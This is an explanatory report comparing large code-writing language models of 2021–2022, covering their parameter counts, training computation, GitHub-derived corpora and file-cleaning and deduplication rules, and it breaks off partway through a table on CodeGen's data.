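# Large Pre-trained Code Models of 2021–2022: Size, Training Data and Openness

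## What is a large code model, and which ones appeared in 2021 and 2022?

A large code model is a neural network that writes computer programs by predicting how a piece of text continues. It is a kind of large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and differs from a general language model mainly in how much of its training data was source code. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (Zheng, Ning and colleagues, 2024), developers either train a new network on code from the start or take an existing general model and train it further on code. The survey identifies Microsoft's GPT-C of 2020 as the first large language model for programming. The field grew quickly after July 2021, when OpenAI published a paper on Codex, whose descendants later powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. By the end of 2022, companies, universities and volunteers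 had announced about a dozen large models that could write code. The largest was 360 times the size of the smallest, and outsiders could download only some of them.

### How a model continues a function

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, illustrate the task with a small Python function that adds 1 to every number in a list:

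```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1."""
    return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

People wrote the first two lines, which give the function's name, its input and a comment in English on what the function should do. Python programmers call such a comment a docstring, and the original version of this one also included two worked examples. The model wrote the third line. The largest Codex model passes the tests for this function in about nine out of ten attempts. It succeeds only about once in 200 attempts at another function in the paper, which has to restore a text whose letters have been rotated in groups of three.

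The model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text or code. A token may be a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given the first two lines, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, here probably `return`, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in for the next prediction. This procedure has no natural end, and Codex would continue into a second function, so Chen and colleagues cut the output off wherever a line began with one of a few strings, such as the keyword that starts a new function or class. They also added tokens for runs of spaces, because code contains far more indentation than prose and GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of 2020, used many tokens for blank space. With this change, the same code took up about 30 percent fewer tokens.

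The model calculates these probabilities using its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is its number of parameters, and the largest Codex model in the paper has 12 billion. During training, software runs through a collection of text and code called the training corpus. At each point, it compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Developers don't have to label the examples or supply the rules of Python, because the right answer is always the next token in the file.

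Pre-training is the first and longest stage of this process, in which the model learns to predict tokens in a large corpus. Fine-tuning is further training of the same model on a narrower corpus, and the amount of data used varies widely. Chen and colleagues made Codex by fine-tuning GPT models on Python files from 54 million public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share their code. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Google's models on only 374 short problems, which raised the share of similar problems solved by about 10 percentage points at most model sizes. Codex learned faster when it started from a GPT model already trained on prose, but contrary to its makers' expectations, the final result was no better than when starting from scratch, perhaps because the code corpus was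 so large.

Training produces a file of parameter values, called weights. Anyone with this file and a powerful enough computer can run the model, inspect it or fine-tune it for another purpose. A model has open weights if anyone may download the file. The alternative is API access, where users send text over the internet to the owner's machines and receive the continuation, on the owner's terms. OpenAI began offering Codex this way on 10 August 2021, in a private beta for businesses and developers (OpenAI, 2021).

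### Decoder-only and encoder-decoder models

Nearly all the large code models of 2021 and 2022 are decoder-only, which means they process text from left to right and predict each token only from those before it. This works well for completing a half-written function. But Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, point out that programmers seldom write a file straight from top to bottom, and that a plain left-to-right model has no easy way to use the code below the point where it is inserting text.

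An encoder-decoder model has two parts. The encoder processes the whole input at once, so the end of a problem description can affect how the beginning is interpreted, and the decoder then writes the output one token at a time. The main example is AlphaCode, which the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind built to solve programming contest problems. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) treat the task as a kind of translation from a long English problem statement into a program. The statements are on average twice as long as the solutions, so AlphaCode's encoder has room for 1,536 tokens and its decoder for 768.

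AlphaCode is an encoder-decoder, which was unusual for a model of its size. *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists 27 models that turn English into code. Eight of them are encoder-decoders, and AlphaCode is the only one of the eight with more than a billion parameters.

### The models in order of appearance

The earliest models came from EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that set out to build free counterparts to GPT-3. EleutherAI published download links for two GPT-Neo models, which came out on 22 March 2021 according to VentureBeat's *GPT-3's free alternative GPT-Neo is something to be excited about*. GPT-J followed in June. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021) describes its performance as comparable to a GPT-3 model of similar size. Google provided computing power for both releases, and the newsletter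 Import AI (2021) found it "quite mysterious" that Google was helping outsiders replicate such models without really acknowledging it.

OpenAI's Codex paper appeared in July 2021 and Google's study by Austin and colleagues in August. The two groups worked independently, and each wrote its own set of Python problems to test its models on. Google's largest model, with 137 billion parameters, has no name in the paper. Zan and colleagues list a Google model of the same size under the name LaMDA, which is the name of the company's dialogue model.

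Late in 2021 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released CodeParrot, a much smaller model for which it gathered Python code using a procedure based on OpenAI's. AlphaCode, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and PolyCoder followed in February 2022. An archived copy of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, *GPT NeoX 20B*, dates from 10 February. Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University created PolyCoder because, they write, nobody had yet released a large open model trained exclusively on code in several programming languages.

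Salesforce's CodeGen followed in March 2022, and Google's PaLM, its code-writing version PaLM-Coder, and Meta's InCoder followed in April. Some surveys, including the one by Zan and colleagues, list CodeGen and InCoder under 2023, when they were formally published. The dates below refer to the first public release or paper.

| Model | Maker | Date | Largest size (parameters) | Main programming languages | Downloadable weights |
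|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | Mixed code within a general text corpus | Yes |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | Mixed code within a general text corpus | Yes |
| Codex | OpenAI | July 2021 | 12 billion | Python | No; API access |
| Model of Austin and colleagues | Google | August 2021 | 137 billion | None singled out in training; tests in Python | No |
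| CodeParrot | Hugging Face | Late 2021 | 1.5 billion | Python | Yes |
| AlphaCode | DeepMind | February 2022 | 41.1 billion | Twelve in pre-training; contest answers in Python and C++ | No |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | Mixed code within a general text corpus | Yes |
| PolyCoder | Carnegie Mellon University | February 2022 | 2.7 billion | Twelve, including C, C++, Java and Python | Yes |
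| CodeGen | Salesforce | March 2022 | 16.1 billion | Six in one version, Python in another | Yes |
| PaLM and PaLM-Coder | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | Many in PaLM; chiefly Python in PaLM-Coder | No |
| InCoder | Meta | April 2022 | 6.7 billion | Chiefly Python and JavaScript | Yes |

DeepMind's AlphaCode and Carnegie Mellon's PolyCoder were each trained on twelve programming languages, eleven of which are the same: C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby, Rust, Scala and TypeScript. The twelfth is Lua for AlphaCode and C for PolyCoder.

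Comparisons with these models also include several smaller or later ones. CodeBERT (2020, 125 million parameters) learned by filling in hidden words, and is better at classifying code or spotting defects than at writing programs. PLBART (2021, up to 406 million) is an encoder-decoder that learned by restoring damaged text. CodeT5 (2021, up to 770 million) is another encoder-decoder, whose uses include writing comments for existing code. Huawei never released the weights of PanGu-Coder (2022, up to 2.6 billion). CodeGeeX (2022, 13 billion), from Tsinghua University, has public weights and handles several programming languages. SantaCoder (around the turn of 2023, 1.1 billion) also has public weights, and can fill gaps in existing code as well as continue it.

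### General models that had seen code

The list includes two kinds of model, so comparing them by size alone would be misleading. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B are general language models that EleutherAI trained on the Pile, its own collection of mostly English text from many sources. According to Chen and colleagues, only 8 percent of the Pile is code from GitHub. The models' ability to program is a by-product of this general training. Zan and colleagues attribute the limited coding ability of GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which have billions of parameters, to the small share of code in their training data.

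Google's 137-billion-parameter model was trained on even less code. Austin and colleagues trained it on web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia, and did not specifically include source files. The code in this data came from tutorials and question-and-answer sites, and pages that mixed code with text supplied 18.7 billion of the 2.81 trillion tokens, or about 0.7 percent. PaLM is also a general model, but its training data included source files.

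CodeParrot and PolyCoder, by contrast, were trained from scratch on code alone, so the only English in their training data came from code comments. DeepMind also began by training AlphaCode on GitHub code, and introduced long English problem statements only when fine-tuning it on contest problems.

Codex and PaLM-Coder fall in between, since they began as general models and were then fine-tuned heavily on code. CodeGen was similarly trained in stages, first on the Pile, then on code in six programming languages and, for the "Mono" version, finally on Python alone. InCoder was trained mainly on code from the start, along with questions and answers from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow.

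Zheng and colleagues reviewed the published evaluations and found that models built for code tended to outperform general models with a similar number of parameters.

### What "Codex" refers to

In this report, "Codex" means the 2021 model, though the name covered several versions. Chen and colleagues describe a family of research models with up to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Python, and state that a distinct production version ran GitHub Copilot. In August 2021, OpenAI put another model behind its API, which it described as "an improved version", most capable in Python but proficient in more than a dozen languages. Zan and colleagues list three of these API models, code-cushman-001, code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002, without giving their sizes.

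Later comparisons can easily miss the difference between the Codex research model and the API model. Xu and colleagues tested code-davinci-001 through the API, but took its listed size of 12 billion parameters and the description of its training data from the research model. They were surprised at how well it did in languages other than Python, and suspected that OpenAI had trained it on additional code. That suspicion is reasonable, and the result is much less surprising if one treats the two models as separate systems. A score for "Codex" should therefore specify which model produced it.

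OpenAI deprecated the original Codex models in March 2023 and reused the name for two new products in 2025. Codex CLI, released in April, is an open-source coding agent that runs on the programmer's own machine. The second product, released on 16 May, is called Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes it as a software engineering agent that works in the cloud on a copy of the user's repository, editing files and running tests for up to half an hour at a time. It ran on codex-1, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with no stated connection to the 2021 Codex.

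OpenAI stopped making a separate Codex model as of GPT-5.4, one of its general models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*. The name now refers only to the agent software. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than five million weekly users and estimated that about a fifth of them were not developers but knowledge workers, who used it for things like reports and spreadsheets. Lojo's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT, Work, and Codex to Linux in Desktop Preview* (2026) describes Codex in August as one part of the ChatGPT desktop app.

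## How large were the models, and how long were they trained?

Most names in the comparison refer to families of models. Developers usually trained one design at several sizes, which let them measure how much each increase in size improved performance. Codex has the widest range, with eight sizes, the largest a thousand times as large as the smallest.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) |
|---|---|
| Codex | 12, 25, 42, 85, 300 and 679 million; 2.5 and 12 billion |
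| AlphaCode | 284 million; 1.1, 2.8, 8.7 and 41.1 billion |
| CodeGen | 350 million; 2.7, 6.1 and 16.1 billion |
| PolyCoder | 160 and 400 million; 2.7 billion |
| InCoder | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| PaLM | 8, 62 and 540 billion |
| CodeParrot | 110 million; 1.5 billion |
| GPT-Neo | 125 and 350 million; 1.3 and 2.7 billion |
| GPT-J | 6 billion |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion |

In *CodeGen*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) matched their three smaller model sizes to GPT-Neo and GPT-J so that they could compare the models directly. Xu and colleagues matched the largest PolyCoder to GPT-Neo for the same reason. CodeGen is a set of twelve models, because Salesforce kept a separate version of each size after each of the three training stages.

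### The sizes OpenAI did not publish

The eight Codex sizes are those of the research models. OpenAI's index of models for researchers matches code-cushman-001, which the company sold through its API, to the 12-billion-parameter Codex. OpenAI published no parameter counts for the other two API models, code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002. In August 2022, a user of OpenAI's developer forum asked for the figures for "da-vinci" and "cushman" (109123326, 2022, *That is the number of parameters with codex?*), and the thread shows no reply.

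OpenAI also used the name davinci for its largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, so the Codex models called davinci may well have been the same size. That would make them about 15 times as large as the 12-billion-parameter model that many comparisons use in their place. But a product name is weak evidence of size, so any chart that plots a davinci Codex model's score against its size relies on an assumed size.

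### Tokens and computation

A parameter count mainly indicates how much memory and computation a model needs to run. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights of the 12-billion-parameter Codex take up 24 gigabytes and those of the largest PaLM more than a terabyte. The count doesn't show how much text the model was trained on, or what kind. On HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 Python problems, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, performed about as well as a Codex model one-twentieth its size.

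The amount of training is the number of tokens the model processed. At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and then the software adjusts the parameters. PolyCoder trained for 150,000 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, for a total of 39 billion tokens.

Size and tokens together give an estimate of the computation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The table below applies this rule to the largest model in each family for which a token count is available. The token counts for CodeParrot, GPT-Neo and GPT-J come from Xu and colleagues, and the others from the models' makers.

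| Model | Parameters | Tokens in training | Tokens per parameter | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot | 1.5 billion | 26 billion | 17 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ |
| PolyCoder | 2.7 billion | 39 billion | 14 | 6.3 × 10²⁰ |
| InCoder | 6.7 billion | 52 billion | 8 | 2.1 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 420 billion | 156 | 6.8 × 10²¹ |
| Codex, code stage only | 12 billion | 100 billion | 8 | 7.2 × 10²¹ |
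| GPT-J | 6 billion | 402 billion | 67 | 1.4 × 10²² |
| CodeGen | 16.1 billion | 1.3 trillion | 81 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| AlphaCode | 41.1 billion | 967 billion | 24 | 2.4 × 10²³ (too high) |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The models differ far more in training computation than in size. PaLM has 200 times as many parameters as PolyCoder, and Google trained it on 20 times as many tokens, so its training took about 4,000 times as much computation. GPT-Neo has the same number of parameters as PolyCoder, but its training took eleven times as much computation.

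Token totals can mislead too, because not all the tokens were code. Xu and colleagues counted only 32 billion code tokens among GPT-Neo's 420 billion, fewer than PolyCoder's 39 billion. But GPT-Neo was trained on more Python, with 4.3 billion tokens to PolyCoder's 2.5 billion. CodeParrot had one of the smallest training runs in the table, but all 26 billion of its tokens were Python, about six times GPT-J's 4.1 billion.

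Google's 137-billion-parameter model of 2021 is missing from the table for a different reason. Its corpus contained 2.81 trillion tokens, but the size of a corpus doesn't show how much of it the model was trained on. PolyCoder's training, for example, ended before it had gone through all of its data.

### Where the estimates are rough

*InCoder* (Fried, Aghajanyan and colleagues, 2023) reports how much computation its training took, which allows a check on the rule. The reported figure is 3.0 × 10²¹ operations, and the rule gives 2.1 × 10²¹. A likely reason for the gap is that large training runs often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. This adds about two operations per parameter per token, and would raise the estimate to 2.8 × 10²¹. The rule also leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to earlier ones. An error of this size matters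 little when the models differ by factors of thousands.

The estimate for AlphaCode is further off because the rule assumes that every token passes through every parameter, and AlphaCode is an encoder-decoder. In the largest model, input tokens pass through the encoder, which has only 8 of the 64 layers, and output tokens pass through the other 56. Li and colleagues' token counts include both kinds. They equal the number of steps times the examples per step times 2,304, which is the encoder's 1,536 tokens plus the decoder's 768. If all the layers are about the same size, the true figure is closer to 9 × 10²² operations, less than 40 percent of the estimate in the table.

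This correction also brings the estimate closer to DeepMind's own figure. Li and colleagues write that training took hundreds of petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The uncorrected estimate is about 2,800 petaflop/s-days, and the corrected one is about 1,000. Li and colleagues add that generating AlphaCode's answers also took hundreds of petaflop/s-days.

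The main problem with the Codex figures is that the 100 billion tokens cover only the training on code. The GPT-3 models that Codex started from had already been trained on about 300 billion tokens of general text. Counting both stages gives Codex 33 tokens per parameter instead of 8, and about 2.9 × 10²² operations, twice as many as GPT-J. Chen and colleagues put the first stage at hundreds of petaflop/s-days and the code stage at a similar amount. The rule gives 250 petaflop/s-days for the first stage, which fits their description, but only 83 for the second. They may have meant "similar" loosely, or their figure may have included work that the rule leaves out.

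### Repeated data in CodeGen and Codex

CodeGen's paper lists three training corpora of 386 billion, 119 billion and 72 billion tokens, or 577 billion in total. It also lists 650,000 training steps for the largest model, at 2 million tokens per step, which comes to 1.3 trillion tokens. Both figures can be right if the model trained on the same data more than once.

| Stage of CodeGen-16.1B | Tokens in corpus | Tokens in training | Passes through the corpus |
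|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (mostly English) | 386 billion | 700 billion | 1.8 |
| Code in six languages | 119 billion | 300 billion | 2.5 |
| Python | 72 billion | 300 billion | 4.2 |

The smaller CodeGen models were trained for the same number of steps as the largest but with smaller batches, so they processed less text. The 2.7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 650 billion tokens, and the smallest, with 350 million parameters, on about 325 billion. The smallest model processed less than half of the Pile and went through its Python corpus about once. Because the largest model was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, comparing it with the smallest can't isolate the effect of size.

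Codex probably trained on its data about twice. Its corpus was 159 gigabytes of Python, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of tokens in it. CodeGen divided code into tokens in a similar way, and its Python corpus averaged about 3.3 bytes per token. At that rate, OpenAI's corpus held roughly 49 billion tokens, about half of the 100 billion used in training. InCoder trained on each document exactly once.

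### The hardware

Xu and colleagues trained PolyCoder at Carnegie Mellon on a single machine with eight Nvidia RTX 8000 graphics processors (GPUs), and the largest version took about six weeks. Meta trained InCoder on 248 Nvidia V100 GPUs for 24 days, according to Fried and colleagues. The largest PolyCoder model therefore took about 340 GPU-days to train, and InCoder took about 5,950.

Google, Salesforce and DeepMind used TPU v4 chips, Google's processors for machine learning. Google ran 6,144 of them at once to train the largest PaLM model. Training that model on Carnegie Mellon's machine at PolyCoder's pace would have taken around 460 years, if it had fitted.

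A model's size also affects how its training is organised. Nijkamp and colleagues could fit a CodeGen model of up to about 6 billion parameters, together with the extra values needed for training, into the memory of one TPU board with four chips. They could put a full copy on every board and give each copy different text. The 16.1-billion-parameter model was too large for this, so they divided its parameters among the boards using a software library they wrote for the purpose. DeepMind likewise split its two largest AlphaCode models across chips.

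Training depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. The smaller teams behind PolyCoder and CodeGen both report that they lacked the computing power to search for the best settings, and they mostly borrowed those of earlier GPT models. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from untuned settings.

### What a larger Codex gained

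Chen and colleagues measured how prediction improved with size across the Codex family. They used the loss on Python code that they had kept out of the training data. Loss is a penalty that rises as the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually comes next. The results followed a power law:

loss ≈ (N / 59,200,000)^(−0.13)

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only convert tokens into numbers. Doubling N lowers the loss by about 9 percent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 26 percent. Halving the loss takes a model about 200 times as large. For example, the formula gives a loss of 1 for a model with 59 million parameters and about 0.5 for one with 12 billion. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token is 37 percent for the smaller model and 61 percent for the larger one.

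OpenAI had seen the same kind of smooth improvement in GPT-3, and the Codex result showed that it continued after fine-tuning on code. A laboratory could therefore train a few small models and predict the loss of a large one before training it. However, the Codex models were all trained for 100 billion tokens, so a developer can't use the formula to decide whether to use extra computation on a larger model or on more text.

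Loss is also an imperfect measure of whether a model's programs work. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.1-billion-parameter AlphaCode on contest problems, its loss on new problems began to rise after about 50,000 steps, which is normally a sign that a model is memorising its training data. But the share of problems it solved kept growing well beyond that point. The researchers suggest that the model was moving probability from unusual solutions to typical ones, which raises the loss but helps when one correct program is enough.

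### Models that stopped early

The makers of three of these models wrote that longer training would probably have helped. DeepMind planned to train its larger AlphaCode models on more data than the smaller ones, following a 2020 study of how language models improve with scale. It did so up to the 8.7-billion-parameter model, which processed 1.25 trillion tokens. But it stopped training the 41.1-billion-parameter model at 967 billion tokens, citing limited resources, and Li and colleagues call that model relatively undertrained. The larger model still solved more contest problems than the 8.7-billion-parameter one, so its extra size more than made up for the shorter training.

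PolyCoder's standard configuration was 320,000 training steps, but Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had the resources to train for only 150,000. The loss on unseen code was still falling at the end. They also compared the models after 100,000 and 150,000 steps. The extra training improved all of the largest model's HumanEval scores, while the 400-million-parameter model gained little and did worse when it had 100 attempts at each problem. This suggests that the short training run held back the largest model most.

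InCoder's HumanEval score rose throughout training and was still rising when the model reached the end of its data. Fried and colleagues concluded that more data, more passes over the data or a larger model would all have helped.

### How many tokens per parameter?

A falling loss shows that more training would improve a model, but not that the developer chose the wrong size, because a smaller model trained for longer with the same computation might have been worse. To find the best balance between model size and training data, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 general language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022) that developers with more computing power should increase size and data in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained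 Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and used about as much computation.

By this standard PolyCoder was close to the right size. The best use of its 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations would have been to train a model of about 2.3 billion parameters on 46 billion tokens, and it had 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 39 billion tokens. The team had little computation but used it sensibly. The same calculation suggests about 4.2 billion parameters for InCoder, which had 6.7 billion. PaLM was much too large by this standard. With the same computation, Google could have trained a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens, and the Chinchilla result implies that this model would have predicted text better than the 540-billion-parameter one did. The ratio of 20 tokens per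 parameter comes from general text that the models mostly saw once, so it is only a rough guide for code or for data repeated several times.

GPT-J, GPT-Neo and CodeGen were all trained on well over 20 tokens per parameter. This can still be efficient, because the Chinchilla calculation covers only training compute. A smaller model needs less compute each time it runs, and over enough runs the savings can outweigh the compute used in longer training.

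In *CodeGen2*, Nijkamp, Hayashi and colleagues (2023) at Salesforce trained CodeGen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 200 per parameter, counting five passes through the data. It solved 28 percent of the HumanEval problems with a single attempt each, compared with 20 percent for the team's 16-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 400 billion tokens. Training the smaller model took about one and a half times as much computation. The two models also differed in their data and in how quickly the learning rate fell, and the team did not separate the effects of these differences from that of the extra tokens.

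Developers have since trained models on far more tokens per parameter than PolyCoder's 14. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5-Coder models of 2024 on 5.5 trillion tokens, after 18 trillion tokens of general training. For the version with 7.6 billion parameters, the code stage alone used more than 700 tokens per parameter. Alibaba trained its general-purpose Qwen3 models of 2025, which also write code, on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 4,400 per parameter for the version with 8.2 billion parameters.

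## What code were they trained on, and how was it cleaned?

Nearly all the code these models were trained on came from GitHub, but the developers collected it at different times and in different ways, and discarded very different amounts. For the Python stage of CodeGen's training, Salesforce collected 5,558 GiB of files and kept 217 GiB. The table gives each size in the units its developers used; a gibibyte (GiB) is about 7 percent larger than a gigabyte.

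| Corpus | Source and date | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Python after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GitHub, May 2020 | 179 GB, already without duplicates | 159 GB | 159 GB |
| CodeParrot | GitHub, through BigQuery | 180 GB | About 50 GB | About 50 GB |
| The Pile, code part | GitHub; published January 2021 | Not given | 95 GiB | About 6 GB |
| AlphaCode | GitHub, July 2021 | Not given | 715.1 GB | 54.3 GB |
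| PolyCoder | GitHub, October 2021 | 631 GB | 254 GB | 16 GB |
| CodeGen, six languages | GitHub, through BigQuery | 4,048 GiB | 341 GiB | 56 GiB |
| CodeGen, BigPython | GitHub, October 2021 | 5,558 GiB | 217 GiB | 217 GiB |
| InCoder, code part | GitHub and GitLab, to December 2021 | About 1 TB | 159 GB | 52 GB |

PaLM is missing because Google described its code as a share of the training data. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) put that share at 5 percent in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. That works out to 39 billion of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens, which equals the total number PolyCoder was trained on.

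### Where the code came from

OpenAI collected Python files for Codex from 54 million public repositories. The 179 GB in the table is what remained after Chen and colleagues removed duplicate files and files over 1 MB. They don't give the size of the original download. The corpus is more than a year older than most of the others, so Codex had no examples of libraries that appeared after May 2020.

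Several teams took code from BigQuery, Google's cloud database service, instead of downloading repositories one by one. BigQuery hosts a public copy of open-source code from GitHub, which users can search and export. Hugging Face took more than 20 million Python files from it for CodeParrot. Salesforce used it for the second stage of CodeGen's training, choosing files in C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python, and Meta used it to find extra Python for InCoder. For CodeGen's last stage, Salesforce compiled a separate and much larger Python collection from GitHub, called BigPython.

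EleutherAI's models were trained on code from the Pile, a general corpus of 825 GiB drawn from 22 sources. According to *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), some of these sources were scraped for the project, while others came from the data's owners or third parties. EleutherAI assembled the GitHub code itself. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Pile* that they included it because GPT-3 could write plausible code even though OpenAI had not deliberately collected any for its training.

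GitHub code makes up 11.5 percent of the Pile by file size, but papers usually give its share as about 8 percent because some sources are repeated during training. In one full pass, a model trains on the GitHub code once but on the sources EleutherAI rated most highly more than once, such as Wikipedia (three times) and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange (twice). The full pass therefore covers 1,254 GiB, of which code is 7.6 percent.

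Two teams used popularity as a rough test of quality. GitHub users can give a project a star, much like a bookmark. EleutherAI took code only from repositories with more than 100 stars, and Xu and colleagues required at least 50 for PolyCoder. For PolyCoder, they also limited each language to about 25,000 repositories so that the most popular languages wouldn't dominate the data.

DeepMind based AlphaCode's corpus on a 14 July 2021 snapshot of selected repositories. The corpus holds 86 million files in twelve languages, and C++ accounts for 41 percent of the data. That suits a model built for programming contests, where C++ is one of the two most popular languages.

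Meta's corpus for InCoder is the only one in the table that drew on a second hosting site, GitLab. Fried and colleagues selected about 670,000 repositories whose main content was Python, JavaScript or Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix code with explanations), then took every file in 28 languages from them. They added 57 GB from the forum Stack Overflow, consisting of questions with at least one answer, up to ten answers to each, and up to five comments on each question or answer. The Pile also contains the forum's questions and answers, but not the comments.

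### The cleaning rules

Many GitHub files with a programming language's extension contain little handwritten code. Some hold tables of data, and others were generated by other programs. The same file may also appear thousands of times, because programmers copy whole projects and paste libraries into their own repositories. The teams dealt with these problems using simple rules that overlap a good deal. Line lengths in this table are in characters unless otherwise noted.

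| | Codex | CodeParrot | PolyCoder | CodeGen | AlphaCode | InCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest file | 1 MB | 1 MB | 1 MB | None stated | 1 MB | None stated |
| Longest line | 1,000 | 1,000 | No limit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 tokens |
| Average line, at most | 100 | 100 | No limit | 100 | None stated | 100 tokens |
| Characters in the file | No files with few letters and digits | At least 25% letters and digits | No rule | At most 90% digits | None stated | At least 40% letters, digits and underscores |
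| What counts as a duplicate | Not stated | Identical file | Identical file | Identical file | Identical apart from spacing | Same sequence of words and numbers |

At 35 characters a line, a 1 MB file would have nearly 30,000 lines. People seldom write files that long by hand, so a size limit mostly removes data and machine-generated files.

Programmers usually keep their lines under about 100 characters, but websites often use "minified" JavaScript, from which a tool has stripped the spaces and line breaks to make it load faster. This can put a whole library on one line, so the limit on average line length catches it. The limit on the longest line also catches an otherwise normal program that contains, for example, an image stored as one long string of characters.

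The character rule removes files that are mostly numbers or symbols. CodeGen's version also covers hexadecimal digits, which programmers use to write raw data.

Files generated by other programs are harder to define. For CodeParrot, Hugging Face searched the first five lines of each file for the word "auto-generated" or similar wording. Meta looked for phrases that particular tools, such as the documentation generator Sphinx, leave in their output. OpenAI removed files that were "likely auto-generated" but didn't explain how it recognised them, and Xu and colleagues left this step out of PolyCoder because they couldn't tell what OpenAI had done.

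The CodeGen paper states that Salesforce removed files with an average line length of less than 100 characters, but that rule would have removed almost all normal code. Nijkamp and colleagues evidently meant more than 100, the limit that OpenAI used.

### How software finds duplicates

Comparing every file with every other would take too long, so the teams used hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and identical files always produce the same string. Software can therefore go through the corpus once, keep a list of the strings, and drop any file whose string is already on it. Salesforce used SHA-256, a standard hash function.

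The weakness of this method is that a single extra space produces a completely different string. Suppose two files are identical except for this line:

```python
total = price * quantity
total=price*quantity
```

Suppose two files contain the line `total = price * quantity` and differ only in spacing. The deduplication rules for PolyCoder and CodeGen keep both files. DeepMind's rule for AlphaCode ignores spacing, so it keeps only one. Meta's rule for InCoder also keeps only one, because it compares just the words and numbers, here `total`, `price` and `quantity`. It would still treat the files as duplicates if one had a plus sign in place of the asterisk, although whole files that differ only in this way must be rare.

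None of these rules catches a copy with one renamed variable. Finding such near-duplicates takes a technique such as MinHash, which estimates how much of their content two files share. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (Kaddour, Harris and colleagues, 2023) reports that one 61-word passage appeared more than 61,000 times in C4, a widely used corpus of ordinary web text. A model trained on C4 with near-duplicates removed reproduced memorised text only a tenth as often as one trained on the original.

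### PolyCoder step by step

PolyCoder's cleaning is the easiest to follow, because Xu and colleagues report the size of the corpus after each step. They downloaded the repositories in October 2021, sorted them by main programming language, and kept only the files in that language. This excluded, for example, a Python script inside a C project, and left 38.9 million files.

| Stage | Size | Files | Average file |
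|---|---|---|---|
| Files in each repository's main language | 631 GB | 38.9 million | 16 KB |
| After removing very large and very short files | 424 GB | About 36 million | 12 KB |
| After removing duplicates | 254 GB | 24.1 million | 11 KB |

The team first dropped files over 1 MB and files of fewer than 100 tokens. That removed only 8 percent of the files but a third of the data, so a small number of huge files had made up much of the download. Removing exact duplicates then took out about a third of the remaining files and 40 percent of the remaining data. Even among repositories popular enough to have 50 stars, in other words, about one file in three was a copy of another. (The paper's abstract gives the final size as 249 GB, while its text and its table of languages give 254.)

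Cleaning reduced the data for some languages much more than for others. C shrank from 221 GB to 55 GB and Go from 70 GB to 15 GB, while Python lost only a third of its 24 GB and Scala less than a fifth of its 2.2 GB. C's share of the corpus fell from 35 to 22 percent.

Xu and colleagues report that cleaning removed about 60 percent of PolyCoder's data and 70 percent of CodeParrot's, but only 11 percent of Codex's. The Codex figure covers only the drop from 179 GB to 159 GB, after OpenAI had already removed duplicates and the largest files. Those were nearly all that the PolyCoder team removed, so Codex's cleaning was stricter than PolyCoder's.

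### What the other teams removed

Salesforce published figures for each language in CodeGen's corpora. The last column follows from the sizes and token counts in the paper.

| | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Share kept | Tokens | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
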